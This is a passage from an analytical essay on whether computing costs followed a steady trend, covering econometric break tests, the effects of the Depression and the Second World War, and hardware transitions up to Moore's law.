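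Unit root tests usually can't determine which model applies to a technology. Farmer and Lafond had data on 53 technologies, but the series were often only 15 or 20 points long, which they considered much too short for such tests. Instead, they pooled the technologies and compared forecasts. The results were consistent with a random walk, which forecast better than several alternatives. A random walk is therefore the more sensible default when a single cost series is too short to identify the model.

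### The Great Crash and the oil shock

Economists long argued about the same problem in national statistics. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard tests fail to rule out a random walk when a series is actually stationary around a trend with one break. After a lasting drop, the series fluctuates around a new trend line, but the test fits a single line throughout, so the drop looks like a disturbance that never fades.

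Perron therefore allowed for one break at a date chosen in advance. In 14 American series assembled by Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser, he allowed for a sudden change in level at the crash of 1929 and could then reject the random walk for 11 of them. In quarterly postwar American output, he allowed for a change in slope at the oil shock of 1973 and again rejected the random walk. On this reading, only those two shocks had persistent effects. Perron acknowledged that this conclusion depends on accepting that both events came from outside the process that generated the ordinary fluctuations.

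Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, reanalysed the same data with a test that estimates the break date instead of taking it as given, and adjusts the cutoffs for the search. The evidence against a random walk weakened for many of the series but strengthened for several others, presumably because their best-fitting dates were not Perron's. So some of his rejections had depended on assuming that 1929 was chosen without looking at the data.

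Their test allows for a break only if the series is trend-stationary, as Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007) explain in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*. If the series is instead a random walk whose average step changes, a test of this type will wrongly reject the random walk almost every time in a large enough sample, according to Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor.

The Zivot–Andrews test could easily mislead someone studying computing. Suppose cost follows a random walk whose average yearly fall becomes much steeper in the 1940s. The test may well reject the random walk, and the forecaster may conclude that cost returns to a trend line after every shock. But the result would rule out only a random walk with the same average step throughout.

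### Tests that work for either kind of noise

To test reliably for a break, you need to know whether disturbances fade, but testing that reliably requires knowing where the breaks are. Two groups published methods for avoiding this circularity in 2009.

Perron and Yabu (2009), in *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component*, first estimate α from the deviations around the trend. Ordinary estimates tend to be too low when α is close to 1, so the method corrects them upwards, then sets α to exactly 1 if the corrected estimate is close enough. In the version that Kejriwal and Perron use, "close enough" means within 1/√n of 1, where n is the number of observations. A series of 100 observations is therefore treated as a random walk if the estimate is above 0.90, and a series of 25 if it is above 0.80. The method then subtracts α times the previous year's value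 from each value of the series and of the regression terms, and tests for a break in the transformed data. If the break date is unknown, it combines the test statistics from all the allowable dates in an average that gives more weight to the large ones. The cutoffs for this average are nearly the same whether or not the noise fades, so the forecaster can safely use the higher one in both cases.

Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009), in *Simple, Robust, and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis*, calculate two statistics for the slope change. One uses the level of the series and works best if disturbances fade. The other uses yearly changes and works best if the series follows a random walk. The final statistic is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the one that better suits the noise in the data. Casini and Perron judge the Perron–Yabu test more powerful overall (Perron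 is an author of both works).

Either test is a good choice for a long yearly series. Kejriwal and Perron simulated shorter series and tested them with an extension of the Perron–Yabu test that handles several breaks. When the noise was a random walk and the slope changed by half the standard deviation of the yearly steps, the procedure missed the break in 32% of series with 120 observations and 6% of those with 240. It never missed the break when disturbances faded quickly (α = 0.5). But when they allowed level and slope to break together, it found too many breaks in about a fifth of the 120-observation series, even at α = 0.5.

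No long-run computing series meets even the easier of these conditions before 1940. The simulations use at least 120 evenly spaced observations, far more than exist for the early machines.

### Kinks and curves

A break test can also find a false break when the underlying trend is a smooth curve. If progress speeds up gradually for a century, a bent line will fit much better than a straight one, and the test will place a break somewhere in the middle although nothing sudden happened. To claim a sharp break, the forecaster has to show that a bent line also fits better than a smooth curve.

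Nagy and colleagues made this comparison for six measures of information technology, including calculations per second per dollar. Their bent line has no jump, only a change of slope at a date that the computer chooses. Steve Jurvetson had warned them that picking segments by eye was "too tempting a source of bias". They allowed for correlated noise at irregular dates by making the covariance between two deviations

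σ² exp(−gap/ρ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the gap is the number of years between the two observations and ρ sets how fast the correlation fades. If ρ is five years, machines one year apart have a correlation of 0.82 and machines ten years apart have one of 0.14.

There are two common ways to compare models like these. Both use the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under each fitted model. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log likelihoods, and it suits cases where one model is a special case of the other. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, also works for unrelated models. It equals

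(number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × (log likelihood),

and the model with the lower score wins.

Nagy and colleagues used a likelihood ratio test and rejected the straight line in favour of the bent one for all six measures. But they treated the break date, which they chose by searching the data, as an ordinary extra parameter, so their test finds breaks too easily. The 5% cutoff is 5.99 for two ordinary parameters, while Andrews's table gives 8.68 for one coefficient that changes at a searched date. The correct cutoff for a bend in a trend will differ from both, but borderline results deserve suspicion.

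BIC does not remove this problem in small samples. It accepts two extra parameters if they raise the likelihood ratio statistic by more than 2 ln(n), which is 6.0 with 20 data points and reaches Andrews's cutoff of 8.7 at about 77. With fewer points than that, BIC accepts a bend found by searching more readily than the cutoff does.

The bent line had a better BIC than a smoothly accelerating power function for five of the six measures, but Nagy and colleagues considered the differences much too small to rank the models. Nordhaus had treated the break at the Second World War as a technological revolution, but they declined to interpret their fitted dates that way. They also expected the bent line to forecast poorly, because a model that allows one unexplained change of trend gives no reason to rule out another. They have strong evidence that one straight line does not describe the whole century,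 but only weak evidence of how suddenly the rate changed.

### Simulating a short, irregular series

When the published cutoffs do not fit the data, a forecaster can produce new ones by simulation. Casini and Perron mention a related technique, the bootstrap, as a possible remedy for tests that reject too often when noise is correlated. For a computing series it could work like this:

1. Fit an unbroken trend to the real series and estimate the size and persistence of the noise.
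2. Create an artificial series with machines at exactly the same dates, the same unbroken trend and fresh random noise. Going through the machines in date order, let r = exp(−gap/ρ), multiply the previous machine's noise by r, and add a new random amount with variance σ²(1 − r²). Then add a separate random error for each machine, because two machines from the same year would otherwise have identical noise.
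3. Run the whole search on the artificial series, with the same range of dates and the same choice of terms, and keep the largest statistic.
4. Repeat this 999 times. If 63 of the artificial series match or beat the real statistic, the p-value is (63 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 6.4%.
5. Do it all again with random-walk noise. Here r is 1, and the variance of each new random amount is proportional to the gap. Then try a smooth curve in place of the straight line.

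The simulation has to copy everything the forecaster did. If the forecaster searched three measures of cost and reported the one with the clearest break, the simulation must do the same. If the person who compiled the data kept only record-setting machines, the simulation should generate ordinary machines too, then discard all but the record-setters.

The noise estimate in the first step is the weak point. If a series really has a break, fitting an unbroken trend makes the noise look larger and more persistent than it is, so the test misses real breaks too often. Estimating the noise around a broken trend makes it look too small, because the broken line fits some of the noise, so the test finds false breaks too often. It is sensible to run both versions and treat a break that appears in only one as unproven.

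The early computing data are worse than the later data, and Casini and Perron report that a change in the variance of the noise can badly distort a test for a change in the trend. The simulation should account for this by giving the artificial machines more noise before 1945 than after it.

### What a dozen machines can reveal

The same simulation can measure a test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a break that is really there. The forecaster adds a break of known size to each artificial series and counts how often the search finds it. For a fixed date and independent noise, there is a shortcut. The standard error of a fitted slope is

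σ/√(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average).

Let the noise be one log unit, so a typical machine lies above or below the trend by a factor of about 2.7. That is realistic for early machines, since the five from 1905 to 1939 in the earlier table of dollars per addition per second have almost exactly that much scatter.

For twelve machines spread evenly over 1900–1939, the squared distances from the mean year add up to about 1,800, so the standard error is 1/42.4, or 0.024 a year. For three machines dated 1930, 1935 and 1940, the sum is only 50, and the standard error is 0.14. As a rule of thumb, an effect must be at least 2.8 standard errors for a 5% test to detect it four times out of five. The smallest effect that meets this threshold is 0.07 a year for the twelve machines and 0.40 a year for the three.

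The table applies this to some disputed effects, using Moravec's early rate of 0.17 a year and Nordhaus's rate of about 0.02. The 1930s rows generously treat the earlier slope as known exactly.

| Effect | Machines | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls at 0.17 a year over 1900–1939, not at 0.02 | 12 | Over 99% |
| Cost falls at 0.02 a year over 1900–1939, not at zero | 12 | 14% |
| Cost doubles in 1930 and stays on the higher line | 12 | 11% |
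| A fall of 0.17 a year stops completely in the 1930s | 3 | 22% |
| A fall of 0.02 a year stops completely in the 1930s | 3 | 5% |
| The yearly fall becomes 0.40 faster in the 1930s | 3 | 81% |

A 5% test reports a break 5% of the time when nothing has happened, and in the fifth row it does no better than that. If Nordhaus is right about the slow pace before the war, no test on data like these could show that the Depression stopped progress, because progress was already so slow. If Moravec is right, the test would still miss a complete stop more than three times out of four. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the size of the noise is known. If the forecaster had to estimate it from the three machines alone, the slope would be significant only if it were 12.7 estimated standard errors from the expected value, rather than 1.96.

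A level shift is hard to detect because a jump between the nine machines before 1930 and the three after it would look much like a slightly different trend through all twelve. The standard error of the jump is 1.01 log units, so cost would have to jump about seventeenfold for the test to detect it four times out of five.

A temporary effect of any size can be missed if no machines in the data date from the years it lasted. If cost doubled in 1931 and was back on trend by 1934, data from only 1930 and 1935 machines would not reveal the change. If the noise is a random walk with no measurement error, the estimate of a decade's average rate of change depends only on the first and last values, so adding machines between them does not improve it. With yearly steps that have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error over ten years is 0.06, regardless of the number of machines.

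Better data would help if the noise is independent. To detect a doubling in 1930 four times out of five, a forecaster would need about 200 evenly spread machines at the present noise level, or the original twelve with noise of only a quarter of a log unit (roughly 28%). The year-by-year catalogue prices suggested earlier might come close to that noise level, and they would probably do more to settle the question than any improvement in the statistics.

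### Common errors and their symptoms

| Error | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the date from the chart and testing it as if fixed | The break is significant by the fixed-date cutoff but not by the search cutoff | Search all dates, and do the same in the simulations |
| Treating correlated noise as independent | Long runs of machines lie on the same side of the fitted line, and the test finds breaks in almost every period | Use a test that is valid for either kind of noise, or simulate both |
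| Ignoring uneven sampling | The break falls at the edge of a gap, or disappears when one machine is left out | Keep the real dates in the simulations and leave out each machine in turn |
| Using one noise level for good and bad data | The scatter is much wider on one side of the break | Estimate the noise separately for each period |
| Reading "no break found" as "no break" | The analyst gives a p-value but no range for the size of the break | Give a confidence interval and the power of the test |

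The last error is the easiest to make with early computing data, and an interval makes it obvious. If the three machines from 1930, 1935 and 1940 showed cost falling at exactly Moravec's 0.17 a year, a test would find no break, and a chart would show the trend running straight through the Depression. But the 95% interval for the yearly fall would run from −0.11 to 0.45. The data would be consistent with computing getting more expensive throughout the decade, or with it already getting cheaper about as fast as it did after the war.

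## What happened to computing costs in the Depression and the Second World War

### The break in the 1940s

Nordhaus searched his series for the best-fitting break date and found 1944, although he could not confidently rule out neighbouring years. He also fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of cost for 235 machines, letting the slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. Up to 1945, cost fell at a log rate of 0.006 a year, which would halve it in a little over a century. The standard error was 0.010, so there may have been no progress at all. From 1945 to 1955, cost fell at a log rate of 0.451 a year, halving about every year and a half.

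The change in slope is 0.445, with a standard error of 0.065. The square of their ratio is 46, well above the cutoff of about 9 for a change in one coefficient when the break date is chosen by searching the data. Persistent noise would not easily explain the change either. If cost had followed a random walk since 1850 with yearly steps of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.2 × √(1/95 + 1/10), or 0.066, almost the same as Nordhaus reports. The steps would have to be more than twice as large for the break to fall below the cutoff.

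Because the lines have to meet, a sudden drop in cost around 1945 would appear partly as a steeper slope over the following decade. But cost kept falling almost as fast after 1955, so a single drop cannot fully explain the faster decline.

The prewar slope is less certain than its standard error suggests. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.026 a year to a rise of 0.014, which seems to rule out Moravec's fall of 0.17. But the interval reflects only the scatter of machines around the line, and an error shared by a whole class of early machines does not average out. Nordhaus found that estimates of an early machine's performance could differ by a factor of three. Even so, changing the estimated annual fall from 0.006 to 0.17 over the forty years to 1940 would take a combined error of a factor of about 700.

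The paper recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo that gives some idea of how little mechanical calculators had improved on older tools by the end of the war. The American army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan faced a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry. The abacus user took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, while the calculator operator took 120. The abacus user won four of the five events.

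Nordhaus also compared the median machine of each period, and his figures show that speed improved well before cost did. The median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as powerful as that of 1900–39, but the cost of a computation fell only by a factor of 3.6. Cost fell much more with the machines of the 1950s.

A probable misprint in the paper makes computing costs appear to rise between the 1940s and the 1950s. The paper gives a median cost of $76.40 per million units of computing power for the 1950s, three times its figure of $25.70 for the 1940s. But its table of growth rates shows cost falling at 0.389 a year between the two decades. Judging by the figures for computing power, the two medians are about nine years apart, and nine years at that rate would bring $25.70 down to about $0.77. The 1950s median was therefore almost certainly meant to be $0.764, and the growth rates are the better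 figures to use.

### A sharp break or a smooth curve

Nagy and colleagues reached a less definite result with other data. Their six series cover information storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each measured once on its own and once per dollar. Besides the bent line described earlier, they fitted a curve whose steepness can change smoothly:

log y = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt)),

where y is performance, t is the date, and α and β set the level and speed of the trend. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. If λ were −0.1 and the doubling time were ten years in 1900, for instance, it would be about three years in 2000 and would reach zero in 2044.

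All six estimates of λ were negative and statistically significant, so Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth in every series. The six series describe only three technologies, so this is weaker evidence than six independent rejections would be. Performance can't become infinite, so the curve has to fail at some point, but the estimated date was too uncertain to be meaningful.

This curve and the bent line scored too similarly to show whether the acceleration had been gradual or sudden. Kurzweil's double exponential usually scored slightly worse. Nagy and colleagues also offered a theory of their curve, in which each record-breaking innovation has to wait for the last of many necessary parts. But the theory can produce accelerating, steady or slowing progress, depending on how the waiting times are distributed, so it gives no independent reason to expect a smooth acceleration.

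Smooth acceleration and a sharp break differ most in the decades before the war. If progress accelerated smoothly, calculators should have improved faster in the 1930s than in the 1910s, and Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance rose about 2,000-fold between 1905 and 1939. With a sharp break, price-performance could have stayed nearly flat over that period, and Nordhaus's estimated pre-war slope gives a gain of about 23%. Measured by purchase price per addition per second, the Bell Labs Model I of 1939 was slightly worse value than the Burroughs Model 9 of 1905. Even the unusually cheap Victor of 1919 was only eight times better value than the Burroughs.

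That is strong evidence against Kurzweil's curve, although other curves could start more slowly. To fit Nordhaus's estimates, a curve would have to stay almost flat until about 1940, reach a rate of about 0.45 within a few years and then stop accelerating, because cost fell no faster in the decade after 1955 than in the decade before. Such a curve would do nearly all its bending in one decade, so it would differ little from a sharp break.

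A series of record-setting machines, like the one Nagy and colleagues used, is poorly suited to showing what happened to computing costs in the Depression and the Second World War, because it has few points in the years when progress was slow. The slowdown in processors after 2005 is evidence against a curve that accelerates forever, but we can infer little from it about the 1940s.

Another chronology, in the 1999 paper *What Next?* on research goals for information technology, puts the first change in pace after the war. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, according to the paper, and every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985. On this account, vacuum tubes belong to the slow period, and the pace picked up with transistors.

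The disagreement may come entirely from where the first period ends. Doubling every seven years for seventy years gives a 1,024-fold gain. Nordhaus's slopes imply 55 years of almost no progress up to 1945, then 15 years of very fast progress, for a total gain of about 1,060-fold by 1960. A single line from 1890 to 1960 would therefore show the same overall improvement but hide the break.

### The few machines from the Depression

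None of these results isolates the 1930s. Nordhaus's regression has one slope for all years before 1945, and his medians treat 1900–39 as a single period. The growth rates imply that the typical machine from 1900–39 is about 24 years older than the typical machine from the 1940s, so it probably dates from the early 1920s.

As the power calculations showed, data on so few machines can probably rule out a catastrophe, such as a lasting seventeenfold jump in cost, but not a doubling of cost or a complete halt in its decline for several years. The Depression therefore had "no visible effect" only in the sense that these data would not have revealed an effect of plausible size.

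More fundamentally, the Depression is weak evidence that today's trend is robust, because the rapid fall in cost began after it. The fast trend that AI forecasters extrapolate has never gone through a slump of that depth and length.

### Was the Depression a productive time for technology?

Evidence from the wider economy could help fill the gap. The economic historian Alexander Field (2003) argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. He measured this by multifactor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital.

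The choice of years matters because measured productivity tends to fall in a slump, when factories run well below capacity. John Kendrick, who compiled much of the data, had compared 1929 with 1937 and found that productivity grew more slowly than in the 1920s. But about 14% of the labour force was still unemployed in 1937. Field used 1941 instead, when unemployment was under 10% and most of the United States' wartime spending was still to come. The table shows some of the growth rates he calculated from Kendrick's figures.

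| Yearly growth in multifactor productivity, % | 1919–29 | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private economy, excluding farms | 2.02 | 2.31 | 1.29 |
| Telephones | 1.60 | 2.01 | 0.53 |
| Electric utilities | 2.51 | 5.55 | 5.87 |
| Railroads | 1.63 | 2.91 | 2.56 |

In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) reports that industrial research employment also grew, from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. He thinks part of the benefit came later, because businesses exploited some techniques developed in the 1930s only after the war.

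The main objection is that workers were becoming better educated, and if the data count an hour of more skilled work as the same input as before, the extra output looks like technical progress. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, corrected for education within each occupation and estimated productivity growth of 1.86% a year for 1929–41. That is less than their figures of 1.98% for 1948–60 and 2.21% for 1960–73, so on these estimates productivity did not grow fastest in the 1930s. But it is well above their average of 1.3% for 1899–1941, and the more relevant finding, that productivity kept growing through the Depression, still holds after the correction.

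Robert Gordon also objected that firms kept old buildings and equipment in use for longer during the Depression and the war than the standard statistics assume. If so, the economy had more capital than those statistics show, and less of its growth came from technology. Field replied that equipment does less useful work each year as it ages, which Gordon's adjustment ignores.

Even if Field is right about the economy, we can learn little about calculators from his figures. Calculators were manufactured goods, and in *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years*, Field (2006) found that manufacturing productivity grew only half as fast during the Depression as in the 1920s. Much of the improvement was in other industries, such as transport and utilities. Computing and office equipment also made up only 0.1% of the capital stock in 1945, according to Nordhaus's figures,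 so calculator makers could have stagnated or improved quickly without noticeably affecting the national totals.

Even if calculators did keep pace with the rest of the economy, their productivity would have risen by only about a third in twelve years, at 2.3% a year. That gain would be too small to see in the data, because individual calculators of the period typically lie above or below the trend by a factor of 2.7. A long-run chart of computing costs would therefore look flat over these years even if this was the most technologically progressive decade of the century.

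### What wartime factories showed about experience

Field is more sceptical about the war. He notes that output per hour in the munitions industries rose by about 25% between 1939 and 1944, which was respectable but far below the famous gains in aircraft and shipbuilding. In his 2026 article, he adds that productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell sharply between 1941 and 1945. Factories had to switch to products they had little experience of making, they ran short of materials, and much of what they learned became useless when those products were discontinued.

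This can be true even though Lafond and colleagues found falling unit costs in their study of wartime production. A factory might need ten hours of work to make a refrigerator, then switch to a weapon of equal value that at first takes twenty. If experience cuts that to twelve, the workers have learned quickly, but the factory is still less productive than before the war.

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, Lafond and colleagues estimated

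Δy = μ + ωΔx,

where Δy and Δx are the monthly changes in the logarithms of cost and cumulative production, μ is the part of the change that comes with time, and ω is the response to experience. Because wartime orders surged and then collapsed, the regression can compare months when experience grew quickly with months when it grew slowly.

For this to work, demand must not depend on cost. The main evidence that it didn't is how the government chose suppliers. In 1940, price was one of twelve criteria for awarding contracts. By March 1942, only three criteria remained, the first being speed of delivery, and price had been dropped. Companies that learned quickly may still have won more orders, so this evidence does not fully separate demand from cost.

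Lafond and colleagues applied the method to three sets of records. The third column below shows the fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative production, calculated from their estimates of ω.

| Records | What they measure | Fall in cost per doubling | Share of the total fall that came with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Hours of labour per unit | 14% | 33% |
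| 523 military products | Unit cost early and late in the war | 4% | 60% |
| 7 branches of military procurement | Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

In the labour records, for example, hours per unit fell at a log rate of 0.066 a month. Time accounted for about 0.022 of this and experience for the rest. Averaging over the three data sets gives the roughly even split between the two, but the contract prices add little support for it. With so few branches, the effect of experience was not quite significant at the 5% level, and it disappeared when Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend.

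The split also depends on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which often had to be guessed. Prewar aircraft production was assumed to be a fifth of wartime production, because American factories made around 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Other plausible assumptions often gave time a larger share, up to about 70%.

"Experience" in these results may also stand for other things that grew with production. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research spending figures for each product. They also cite Peter Thompson's work on Liberty ships, a type of mass-produced cargo ship, which found that new equipment explained most of the gain earlier writers had credited to learning.

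### How far munitions resemble computers

The biggest difference is that wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design. Boeing, for example, settled the main design of the B-17 bomber after building 134, then made almost 7,000 more with only small changes. Lafond and colleagues warn that these fixed designs limit what their results can show about products that improve through a succession of new designs. Many computers of the 1940s were one-offs, so they lacked the repeated production that an experience curve depends on.

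Ordinary production experience also cannot have been the main cause of the postwar fall in cost. Nordhaus estimates that cost fell about 90-fold between 1945 and 1955. Even if cost had fallen 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a generous rate compared with those in the table, a 90-fold fall would have taken 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase in cumulative production. Starting from ten computers in 1945, the world would have had to build more than ten million by 1955.

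Calculators were more comparable to munitions because manufacturers sold them in large numbers. Nordhaus estimates that cumulative production rose from about 8,200 machines in 1900 to 910,000 in 1920, nearly seven doublings. If each doubling had cut the price of a calculator by 14% to 20%, prices would have fallen by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. But this would hardly have reduced the cost of a computation, because nearly all of that cost was the operator's wages.

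The wartime results probably apply better to modern chips than to ENIAC. Once a chip goes into production, its design changes little and the manufacturer makes it in huge numbers, much like a bomber. The results are harder to apply to the move from one generation of chips to the next. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of memory chips by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow that found experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases. A surge in demand might therefore make an existing chip cheaper without much improving its successor, unless the extra revenue also pays for research.

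### War or electronics

That leaves two main explanations for the break. The war may have caused it by creating a customer for machines that no business would have paid for. Or advances in electronics might have transformed computing at about that time even without the war. Dating the break more precisely would help only a little in telling these explanations apart, because the events are so close together. In Nordhaus's data, machines built from relays (electrically operated switches) first appear in 1939, machines using vacuum tubes in 1942 and ENIAC in 1946.

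Productivity growth slowed in the economy as a whole after 1941, according to figures that Field reports, and it slowed even more in telephones, an industry that already relied on relays and vacuum tubes. Whatever happened to computing was therefore more specific than a general wartime stimulus, which should have sped up productivity growth in other industries too. The cause could still have been military, since armies wanted ballistic tables and weapons calculations far more than they wanted better telephone service. Field also lists radar and microwave technology among the war's lasting benefits, and engineers who learned electronics on radar could use it in computers.

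How long the faster progress lasted is more informative. A temporary burst of spending might lower cost quickly for a few years, but cost should return to its old rate of decline when the spending ends. Cost was still falling at more than 0.4 a year in the decade after 1955. Electronics explains this more easily than a temporary burst of spending does, because it gave engineers a technology they could keep improving. This isn't conclusive, since military demand for computers continued into the Cold War.

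Electronics also shifted most of the cost of computing from clerks' time to hardware. Suppose hardware costs fall at 0.30 a year and wages stay the same. If hardware is 2% of the cost of a computation, as it was for the Victor, the total falls at only 0.006 a year, but if it is 96%, as it was for ENIAC, the total falls at 0.29. The total can therefore start falling much faster even if hardware costs fall no faster than before. This can't be the whole explanation, because the purchase price per addition per second also fell abruptly in the 1940s after decades of little progress.

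On balance, electronics better explains the new slope, but the war may well explain its timing. Bell Labs, a telephone company's research laboratory, had a relay computer in 1939, before the United States entered the war, so some work was under way without military demand. But civilian buyers might have taken years longer to pay for a machine on the scale of ENIAC.

Even a short head start would have had a large effect. If the war brought the faster trend forward by two years, computing in 1955 would have cost about 2.4 times as much without the war, and a five-year head start would make that about nine times. In both cases, the war would have caused a lasting drop in the level of costs, but the faster decline would have begun later anyway. We cannot tell from the cost series how long the head start was, because there is no 1940s without the war to compare it with.

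## Whether changes of hardware technology broke the trend

Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, integrated circuits put many transistors on one chip, and AI developers moved from ordinary processors to GPUs. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil attributes the smooth long-run trend to such changes. He describes the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to continue the same trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. If he is right, a slowdown in one technology is no reason to lower a long-run forecast, because another technology will take over.

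### How S-curves could add up to a smooth trend

The argument assumes that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly while engineers learn to use it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. According to the 2023 forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, studies of recent years find slower growth than Kurzweil did because they measure one technology's curve rather than the trend across successive technologies.

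For a single technology, the gain in the natural logarithm of price-performance by year t might be

G = K / (1 + e^(−s(t − m))),

where K is the total gain, s is the steepness and m is the midpoint year. In an invented example with K = 8 and s = 0.25, cost falls at 0.50 a year at the midpoint but only 0.14 a year ten years later. Now suppose that each technology adds its gains to those of its predecessor, and that a new midpoint arrives every 20 years. Cost then falls at 0.40 a year on average, although the rate swings between 0.28 and 0.53. If one successor comes ten years late, the rate drops to 0.09 in the gap.

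So S-curves produce a smooth trend only if successor technologies arrive on time and bring gains of similar size. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) describes how chipmakers and their suppliers helped with the timing by using a shared roadmap to bring many separate technologies to market together. New chip generations came about every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that. But all of those generations used silicon transistors, so they are weak evidence of whether a replacement for silicon would arrive on schedule.

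Long stalls between technologies, or a different lasting rate of cost decline after each change, would count against the succession argument. A big change of rate midway through a technology's life is harder to judge, because a defender can always call an acceleration the steep part of an S-curve and a slowdown the top of one. To make the argument testable, a forecaster has to list the technologies and their starting dates before looking at the costs, and set how long a slowdown can last before it counts against the argument.

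### The cost of computing after 1955

The table compares the rates from 1945 onwards in Nordhaus's regression with the average rates that Kurzweil's formula implies for the same periods.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Change in rate (standard error) | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 0.451 | | 0.31 |
| 1955–65 | 0.425 | −0.026 (0.108) | 0.35 |
| 1965–75 | 0.363 | −0.062 (0.098) | 0.40 |
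| 1975–85 | 0.216 | −0.147 (0.078) | 0.45 |
| 1985–95 | 0.743 | +0.527 (0.083) | 0.51 |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | −0.135 (0.114) | 0.58 |

Transistor computers first appear in Nordhaus's data in 1956, and the rate barely changed around that date. This is the best evidence for a smooth transition, although the 95% interval for the change runs from a slowdown of 0.24 to an acceleration of 0.19.

The microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on one chip, arrived in 1971, and progress over the following years was the slowest since World War II. None of the three successive slowdowns is individually significant at the 5% level, but together they halved the rate of progress. Nordhaus could not establish when or why progress slowed and left the question open.

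The rate of improvement more than tripled around 1985. The change is 6.3 times its standard error. The square of that is about 40, far above the cutoff of about 9 that applies when the break date is found by searching the data. The date is approximate because Nordhaus allowed the trend to change only at ten-year intervals.

His measure of performance also changed at about this time, as it had in 1944. From 1984, he used benchmark programs instead of simple counts of instructions per second. This change could explain the whole acceleration only if the new benchmarks exaggerated progress almost 200-fold within a decade. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, can be measured without benchmarks, and its growth also accelerated. In the median machine, it grew at 0.04 a year between the 1970s and the 1980s, and at 0.30 a year between the 1980s and the 1990s.

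The shift from large computers to small, cheap ones probably explains more. The median computer of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as that of the 1970s and had half the memory, but each computation cost about a twelfth as much. After small computers took over, their processors improved very quickly.

The microprocessor's growth looks like an S-curve, with a slow start in the 1970s and a steep middle after 1985. The handover from older machines does not look smooth, because they had slowed well before the new ones reached their fastest growth. The measured rates varied between 0.22 and 0.74, a much wider range than in the invented example with well-timed successors.

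Kurzweil's formula is a fair summary of how far computing costs fell over six decades, but a poor guide to how fast they fell in any one decade. Shifted up or down to fit Nordhaus's estimates as closely as possible, his curve stays within a factor of about four of them from 1945 to 2006, while the best straight line misses by up to a factor of eight. But for the first forty years, the formula implies that progress was speeding up, while the estimates show it slowing down.

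### Matching breaks to technologies

A break in the trend can fall near the start of a new technology by chance, and a placebo check measures how easily this happens. The technologies in Nordhaus's data start in 1902 (electromechanical), 1939 (relays), 1942 (vacuum tubes), 1956 (transistors) and 1971 (microprocessors). A break counts as a match if it falls within a window of three years on either side of one of these dates. The 1939 and 1942 windows overlap, so the five windows together cover 30 of the 107 years from 1900 to 2006, or 28%.

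The data contain two clear breaks, in 1944 and around 1985. Only the first falls inside a window for a change of hardware technology. If two dates were picked at random, at least one would fall inside a window 48% of the time, so one match out of two is no evidence that new technologies cause breaks.

Adding more milestones makes the explanation look better but doesn't make it stronger. Nordhaus also mentions von Neumann's computer architecture (1945), ENIAC (1946), the transistor (1947), the programming language Fortran (1954), the Apple I (1976), the IBM PC (1981), Microsoft Windows (1983) and the World Wide Web (1989). With these included, the windows cover 51% of the century, including every year from 1968 to 1992. The 1985 break now has a match, but a break in any other year of that period would have one too.

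The check doesn't show that electronics was unimportant in the 1940s, because the case for electronics never rested on the closeness of two dates.

### Whether Moore's law was ever steady

The best-known version of the trend is Moore's law, though Lafond and colleagues use the name for any pure time trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that the number on the most complex chips would double about every two years. Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that none of the law's common versions had ever been valid. Mollick (2006) also found that the law's actual performance did not seem to match the praise for it.

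Tuomi fitted separate trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors. Counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The annual growth rate, in natural logs, therefore fell by more than half, from 0.38 to 0.25 and then to 0.15.

Over the whole period, though, a two-year doubling fits transistor counts well. Starting from 2,250 transistors in 1971, it gives 52 million by 2000, and the Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million. The trend recovered because Intel began putting memory on the same chip as the processor. One Celeron of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a few months later had 19 million because it added memory. Whether the trend survived therefore depends on whether adding memory counts as the same kind of progress as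 the earlier increases.

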